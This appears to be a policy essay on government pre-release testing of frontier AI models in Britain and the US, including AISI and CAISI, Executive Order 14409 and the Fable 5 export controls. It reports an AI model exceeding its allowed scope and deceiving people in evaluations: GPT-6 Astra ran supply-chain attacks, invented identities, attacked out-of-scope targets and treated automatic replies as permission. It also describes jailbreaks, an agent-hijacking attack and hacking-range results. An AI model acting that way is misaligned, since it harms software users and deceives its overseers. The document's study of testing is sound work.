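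OpenAI gave AISI both kinds of access between May and August 2025, when AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring. Testers need the guidance because they can't tell whether a guardrail has failed without knowing what the developer meant it to block. The monitoring models help them judge which attempts OpenAI would have noticed, which matters because a jailbreak that works once and gets the attacker's account banned is less dangerous than one that nobody detects.

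In the capability test, testers give the model a task with a clear end point, such as retrieving a hidden file from a network, and repeat it several times. They also limit how much text the model may process. In its April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that the model was still making progress as it neared the limit. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore get further than the score suggests.

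In the guardrail test, experts attack the protected version of the model and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. They also look for weaknesses in the software around the model. In 2025, CAISI's researchers combined flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a known hijacking technique that corrupts the background data an agent relies on. CyberScoop reports that they could take over another user's agent about half the time. Testers who examined only the model, or only the software, could easily have missed this attack.

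The institute then reports its findings privately to the developer, because publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. The developer repairs the fault, and the institute tests the repair if there is time and the developer provides the right version. AISI could not check OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 because of the configuration problem.

Publishing the results is the last step, and it often happens in two parts. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out the same day and included short sections on AISI's tests. AISI published its full report on 28 September. For the 25 days in between, companies deciding whether to use the model had mainly OpenAI's account of what the British government had found.

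### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums promising to give it access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and its own AI Action Plan.

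On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the agreements allow:

- CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do other research on them with the developers.
- Its testers may work in classified settings, where they can use information that the developer's own staff may not be allowed to see.
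- Experts from other agencies can take part, and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI runs on AI and national security.

According to NIST, developers "frequently", though apparently not always, supply models with reduced or removed guardrails. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is a lot of experience for a small office, but the number doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any of them changed a release.

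*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials soon told CAISI to take down the announcement. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order gives security agencies the lead role in a new voluntary review, in which developers let the government see covered frontier models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Some officials complained that the review duplicated CAISI's work.

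CAISI kept testing, but in private. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, and the reports had not resumed by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

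NIST still publishes guidance on how to test models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft from early 2026 on tests that a computer can run and score without human judges. Another draft followed on 24 November, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 15% complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is five percentage points, regardless of how expert the model's answers look.

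This guidance is useful to other testers and may make results from different laboratories easier to compare. But a hospital or bank choosing a model needs the test results as well as the methods, and only the methods are still being published.

### AISI's hacking tests

AISI has published far more about its tests in 2026, especially on hacking. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

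These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack combines dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. The earliest in the table is the 32-step range that Mythos Preview attacked in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the May results for a newer version of that model.

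| Range | What the model attacks | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10; newer version, 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with systems that control physical equipment | Mythos Preview, none; newer version, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in | GPT-5.6 Sol, none; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

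Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as the observed one (3 successes versus 6) would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain.

Chance is a much less likely explanation for the Zero Energy results. If a model succeeds 12 times out of 12, its long-run success rate on that test is probably above 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI designed the range with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and built in no deliberate weaknesses, so the models had to find their own routes, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five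 hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A faulty setting also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords, according to an AISI explanation that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but provides little evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points next time.

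AISI believes the models are probably more capable than it has reported. That may be true for an attack from inside the network, but the result could still overstate what the models would achieve from outside. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. It points out that a real attacker would have to get past those safeguards and avoid or outpace any security team watching the network.

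A median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, all 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000 in computing time, far less than five months of skilled work on the range. The larger problem is having a suitable test ready when the model arrives, and a test that the best models pass every time no longer shows differences between them.

### Testing how a model behaves

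After the summer's break-ins, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also wanted to know what GPT-6 Astra would do without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains how AISI tested this before the model's release. AISI asked the model to complete a security exercise, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so it could not harm a real system.

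AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

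The newer model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. A developer could build on the habit of asking, but it offers little protection if the model treats an automatic reply as approval.

The main doubt about this test is that a model may notice it is in a simulation. It might then behave worse than usual because nothing seems to be at stake, or better because it suspects someone is watching. AISI acknowledges the problem and concludes only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

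OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, with safeguards designed to block this behaviour. AISI had tested the model without those safeguards, so releasing it may have been reasonable. OpenAI alone made the decision. AISI suggested that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary, but it could not require either.

AISI had a practical reason to prefer a simulation. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reports that in AISI's July accident, models acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 test runs. One of the models submitted malicious code to a public software project, and a human reviewer had to catch it.

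The AI Security Institute (AISI) then paused its riskiest hacking tests. About two months later, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The pause was sensible, but it came during a busy period for new models, including GPT-6 Astra. Safety failures at a government tester can therefore reduce testing when it is most useful.

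### The White House asks to test first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report that Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

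Anthropic left the UK's AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched for approved partners on 1 September. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, citing its test of GPT-6 Astra.

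The US government had some good reasons for its request. A model that can find thousands of software flaws is valuable to spies, and sharing it more widely makes theft more likely. AISI's accident in July showed that even a careful institute can lose control of a test. With a few weeks of early access, the US government can also use a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

However, American and British hospitals, banks and ministries use much of the same software, so a flaw that threatens one country usually threatens the other. Making AISI wait would also take work away from the better-funded institute, since CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Other US agencies can test models too, but if they miss a weakness, AISI's experts might find it before the public gets the model, provided they have access in time.

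On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

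AISI's access therefore depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the developer's. As long as the developers are American, a decision in Washington can end that access even if Britain pays for excellent testers.

### How far governments can rely on these tests

The best argument for government testing is that governments know things companies don't. An intelligence agency may know where real terrorists have failed in trying to make a weapon, or which defences foreign hackers can already get past. Testers with this knowledge can focus on the answers that would help attackers most. A company can hire former officials, but it can't freely use their secrets. CAISI's classified tests and AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre both use this advantage.

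A government can also act on what it learns without waiting for the developer. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks were at risk. It advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier as out of date. This advice protects people even if an attacker uses a model that AISI has never tested.

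The need for consent is a bigger weakness with some developers than with others. OpenAI has asked the US government to give CAISI more money and responsibility, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the 2024 agreement as a way to test models rigorously before wide release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Developers get skilled testing and can tell customers about it. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse, delay or supply a more limited version of its model, and the companies most likely to do this have the models that most need an outside check.

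Finding no problems is also less convincing when the testing period is short. Suppose that finding a particular jailbreak takes 200 hours of expert work on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. Four testers each working 40 hours a week would miss it about 45% of the time if they had one week, and about 4% of the time if they had four. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and there may be thousands of them. Developers can give governments more time by granting access earlier, although a model that is still changing may behave differently by the time it is released.

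CAISI's weaknesses are mostly political. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started days earlier, to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director while keeping his main job. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

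No law passed by Congress defines or protects CAISI's work, so a future Commerce Secretary could change it or close the center. The Biden administration set up the original institute under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to focus on competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

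Officials have also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. They may be right about the money, but outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result from a tester that publishes nothing and answers to politicians.

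Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for standard safety benchmarks that are public and that people can interpret. But publishing every question would let developers train their models to pass, and some questions would help attackers. An institute could instead keep the tasks secret and publish the method, the number of attempts, the results and any mistakes. Readers know how to discount the Zero Energy result because AISI disclosed its faulty setting. If CAISI made a similar mistake in a private test, a bank or hospital relying on the model would probably never find out.

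## Pre-release review in the United States under Executive Order 14409

CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate review, led by the security agencies, for models that are unusually good at hacking. Participation is voluntary, but before the end of June the government was approving access to a new OpenAI model one customer at a time.

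### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a secret test and a voluntary framework. The test is a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order contains no other definition of the term. Under the framework, according to the text in the Federal Register, a developer can:

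- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The director of the NSA makes the main decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, but it is not entirely clear what that decision covers. Agencies must "determine the threshold", and the director makes "such a determination", which could mean only setting the threshold or also deciding whether each model crosses it. Liu assumes both in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, and the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

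Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, but the clause limits only that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the clause did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Fable 5 ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to take part would have to sue under some other law.

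### From 90 days to 30

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The draft order was milder, asking developers to share their models voluntarily at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but the White House called it off at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the cancellation to doubts among the president and his advisers and to opposition from the industry. The order Trump signed twelve days later is much like the leaked draft, except that the period is shortened to 30 days. CSIS thinks this was probably a compromise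 between officials worried about security and others who feared losing America's lead over China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter 30-day period "a game changer" because developers could fit the review in alongside their other preparations for release. He added that these were calendar days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*.

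The cut is smaller than it looks because the period in the draft ended at public release, while the period in the final order ends at release to trusted partners. The public usually gets a model some time after the partners do, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model called Heron and suspects it is good enough at hacking to be covered by Executive Order 14409. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the order.

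| Day | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | How soon the government must answer |
| 15 | The NSA finds that Heron is above the threshold | Whether the developer learns the score or the threshold, and how it can object |
| 16 | The developer gives the agencies access, under rules on confidentiality and security | When the 30 days begin, and whether Heron's guardrails are on or off |
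| 30 | The developer and the government discuss who should get Heron first | The criteria, and who decides if they disagree |
| 45 | The 30 days end | Whether the agencies can have more time, and what follows if they have found a danger |
| 46 | Trusted partners get Heron | How long they have it before anyone else |
| 76 | The developer releases Heron to the public | Whether the government has any say in this |

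In this example, the public gets Heron 75 days after the developer first asked about it, although the agencies had exclusive access for only 30 days. The developer could shorten the process by asking earlier or by cutting the partner phase, but it can't control how long the NSA takes to answer.

The order's most important gap is what happens on day 45. If the agencies ask for another two weeks, the order doesn't require the developer to agree, but it doesn't require the government to say that it has finished either. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that the developer should be free to release the model when time runs out. To restrict it after that, officials would have to name the law they were using and give written reasons. This would make the deadline meaningful. It might also tempt an agency running late to impose a restriction just in case,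 but the agency would at least have to defend its decision.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House said it would not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

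Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risk" could include far more than hacking, the only risk the order's benchmark measures.

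Developers should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the model people will use, but leaves little time to fix problems. If the agencies found a weakness in Heron on day 40 and it took a month to fix, the developer would have to delay the launch or release the model with the weakness.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The developer's own employees would apparently have limited access too, which could be the most disruptive part of the arrangement for a company whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code. The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face more probing questions about how they built and trained a model, and that collecting these sensitive details in federal systems could attract attackers.

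*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

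The administration has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. On 3 December it announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. It is hard to see why the review framework's basic terms need more secrecy than the accord's.

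### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government started limiting releases before the framework was ready. In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before an American model's release.

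OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it instead gave a preview to about 20 companies, whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the limits applied to all three versions of the model, including Luna, which OpenAI designed to be fast and cheap. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview.

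OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, news came that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Whether the review is a licence in all but name

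Adam Conner, who wrote the October article on the framework's gaps, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Some people who favour much less regulation than he does also hold this view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

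A licence is permission that a company needs before it can lawfully do something. Section 3 doesn't require one, because a developer could ignore the review and release its model without breaking any rule in the order. Conner's claim is about what happens in practice, so it depends first on how much refusing the review would harm a developer.

Refusing to cooperate looks costly. Commerce's order against Fable 5 came two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, and the Pentagon had already tried to shut Anthropic out of government work over a contract dispute. The federal government is also a large customer. Even a developer that thinks punishment is unlikely may have reason to cooperate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short delay would cost it $50 million in sales, while an order taking the model off the market would cost it $1 billion in lost sales, contracts and trust. Cooperating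 costs less if refusing raises the chance of such an order by more than five percentage points.

This doesn't prove that fear explains OpenAI's decision. The company had already been working with the administration on the release and described its cooperation as part of that work. Altman told staff, according to The Information, that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, but a company applying for a permit might well say the same.

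Conner also points to the government's role in deciding who gets access. The order provides only for the developer and the government to choose trusted partners together, but with GPT-5.6 the government approved individual customers. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested went ahead. He has no evidence that this has happened, but the order requires no public record of who got access or why, so outsiders might not find out if it did.

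His remaining evidence is that the government has shown it can stop a model. This is the most important part of the case, but it concerns export controls more than section 3. The Commerce Department would have the same power if Trump had never signed the order, so publishing the framework, or even abolishing it, would leave developers with much the same reason to do as officials ask.

Defenders of the order point to its wording. CSIS called it "light-touch" and doubted it would change much, because five large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought it tried to avoid mandatory licensing but warned against using it to punish companies. Both readings of the text were reasonable, but neither accounted for the order against Fable 5 or the limits on GPT-5.6.

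A better reply is that OpenAI waited only twelve days for approval, a small burden if the agencies used the time to find and fix serious flaws. But the company still had to wait for the government's approval.

Sacks also defended the review by saying that officials intended it only for models that bring a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for minor updates. The White House's science office likewise said that it was not overseeing all new models, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. If the NSA follows this approach, most releases will not need approval.

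But the order mentions a threshold, not a step-change, and the two can work very differently. AISI's results suggest that hacking ability grew quickly between Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year. If the NSA keeps its threshold at the level of Mythos Preview, nearly every new frontier model will soon exceed it. If the NSA raises the threshold with each generation, fewer models will need review, but later models as dangerous as Mythos Preview will go unreviewed. GPT-5.6 also sounds like the kind of update Sacks had in mind, though a version number is a poor measure of ability.

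Conner is therefore largely right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted an open launch but held back at the government's request and went ahead once the government agreed. But he overstates what section 3 itself provides. Too little is public to judge how the framework has worked since August.

In one respect the arrangement is worse for a developer than an ordinary licence, because section 3 guarantees neither a decision the developer can understand nor a way to appeal. De Mooy points out that companies regulated under aviation, medicines or export-control law normally get both. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Calling the review voluntary makes this easier, since officials need not offer an appeal against a review they say they did not require.

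### What has to be secret

The test questions need to stay secret, partly because a developer could otherwise avoid review by training its model to do badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding how long a review lasts or what a company can do about a mistake.

De Mooy compares the review with export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests similar public criteria for AI, based on computing power or on broad types of hacking ability. A developer would then know before it finished training whether to expect a review.

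Computing power is easy to measure, but it becomes less useful as a screen as training methods improve. Suppose the screen is set at 10²⁶ operations, and developers need half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. In two years, a model as dangerous as one that just meets the screen today would need only a quarter as much computing power, so it would fall below the screen and avoid review. Further training that uses relatively little computing power can also make a finished model much better at hacking. The government would therefore have to update the screen regularly and still use the classified benchmark for the final decision.

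Secrecy also affects competition. Smaller developers told Fortune they feared customers would prefer models that seemed to have the government's approval. Large companies that attended the August meeting can plan their releases around rules their smaller rivals haven't seen. The administration could reduce this advantage by giving the unclassified framework to any developer that asked.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

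Liu also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Regulators often do both. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, writes safety standards for aircraft and certifies that new designs meet them. But the FAA's standards are public, so a manufacturer can point to the rule it has satisfied. If the NSA lowered its threshold to catch a particular model, or misread a test result, the developer might have no way to tell.

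The NSA's other work makes the problem worse, because the agency not only defends sensitive American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, sometimes by using software flaws that nobody has repaired. It might want to keep a model away from defenders while it looked for flaws to exploit. The order requires the director to consult civilian officials, who could object, but it doesn't require their agreement.

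Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her reason is sound, but moving the review to CAISI would not be enough as long as CAISI keeps its own results private. A civilian agency would have to publish the general rules and run the process, with the NSA supplying the secret tests.

### Models that the review misses

The order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or tended to deceive its users. The narrow test suits the NSA's expertise in hacking and gives officials fewer excuses to interfere with a release. But it leaves checks for other dangers to developers' own frameworks and CAISI's voluntary tests.

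Even for hacking, the order focuses on release. The 30 days are counted back from the release date, so a developer that used a dangerous model only inside the company would never reach them. OpenAI's July incident at Hugging Face partly involved an unreleased model, so a review tied to release could easily have come too late. The reported limits on employees' access would help only after a developer had submitted the model.

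The framework also leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chinese developers such as Moonshot would have little reason to give the NSA early access anyway. But the exclusion would also apply to an American company about to publish a model's weights. Such a model would benefit most from a check before release, since nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

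## The power to take a model off the market, and the case of Claude Fable 5

A review before release does not help with weaknesses found after release. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 after a weakness was found in the model, which was already public.

Testing a model, advising against its release and stopping it are different powers. CAISI and AISI can test a model and advise its developer, but the developer can ignore the advice. A government stops a model when it makes supplying the model illegal and can punish a developer that keeps supplying it. Requests such as the one to limit GPT-5.6 are harder to classify, because a developer may fear that refusing will lead to an order.

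### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer guardrails, to a small group of trusted partners. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic didn't legally need that approval, and having it didn't protect the company.

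Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's guardrails. Politico reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

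CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in the United States. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer guardrails came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the vetted users more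 than Fable 5's guardrails.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He said the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model had been available to the public for three days before the interruption, which lasted nearly three weeks.

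### Export control law applied to a model

Export controls restrict goods, software and technical information that could help a foreign power. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States usually counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which requires one company to get a licence without creating a public rule for everyone else.

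He cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

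The main legal doubt is whether using Fable 5 involves an export. When a user in Toronto types a question, computers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud host run the model and return the answer. The user never receives the model's parameters. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when it acted against Anthropic.

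Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown thinks the bill shows that legislators consider the existing law insufficient. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes propose a bill only to settle a doubt about existing law.

The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. He also applied the rule on military intelligence to every foreign person, although it concerns only particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

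The precedent could be narrow or very broad. If the bureau was concerned only with dangerous output, such as working attack code, few other products would need a licence. If it regards remote access to any AI model as an export, a company might need a licence to sell ordinary AI services abroad or to let foreign engineers work on its systems.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case once the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so the judge never ruled on whether the order was legal.

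### What the bypass showed

The Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had worked only on requests within its classifiers' safety margin, which were probably harmless.

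This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made the model do. A weak model can match a strong one on an easy task, and the government was presumably worried about harder tasks. Anthropic also had an obvious stake in the result.

CAISI's view gives Anthropic some support. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the guardrails from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". So the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of guardrails that its leadership had treated as a national security problem. CAISI has not published its results, which makes it harder to judge how much support this gives.

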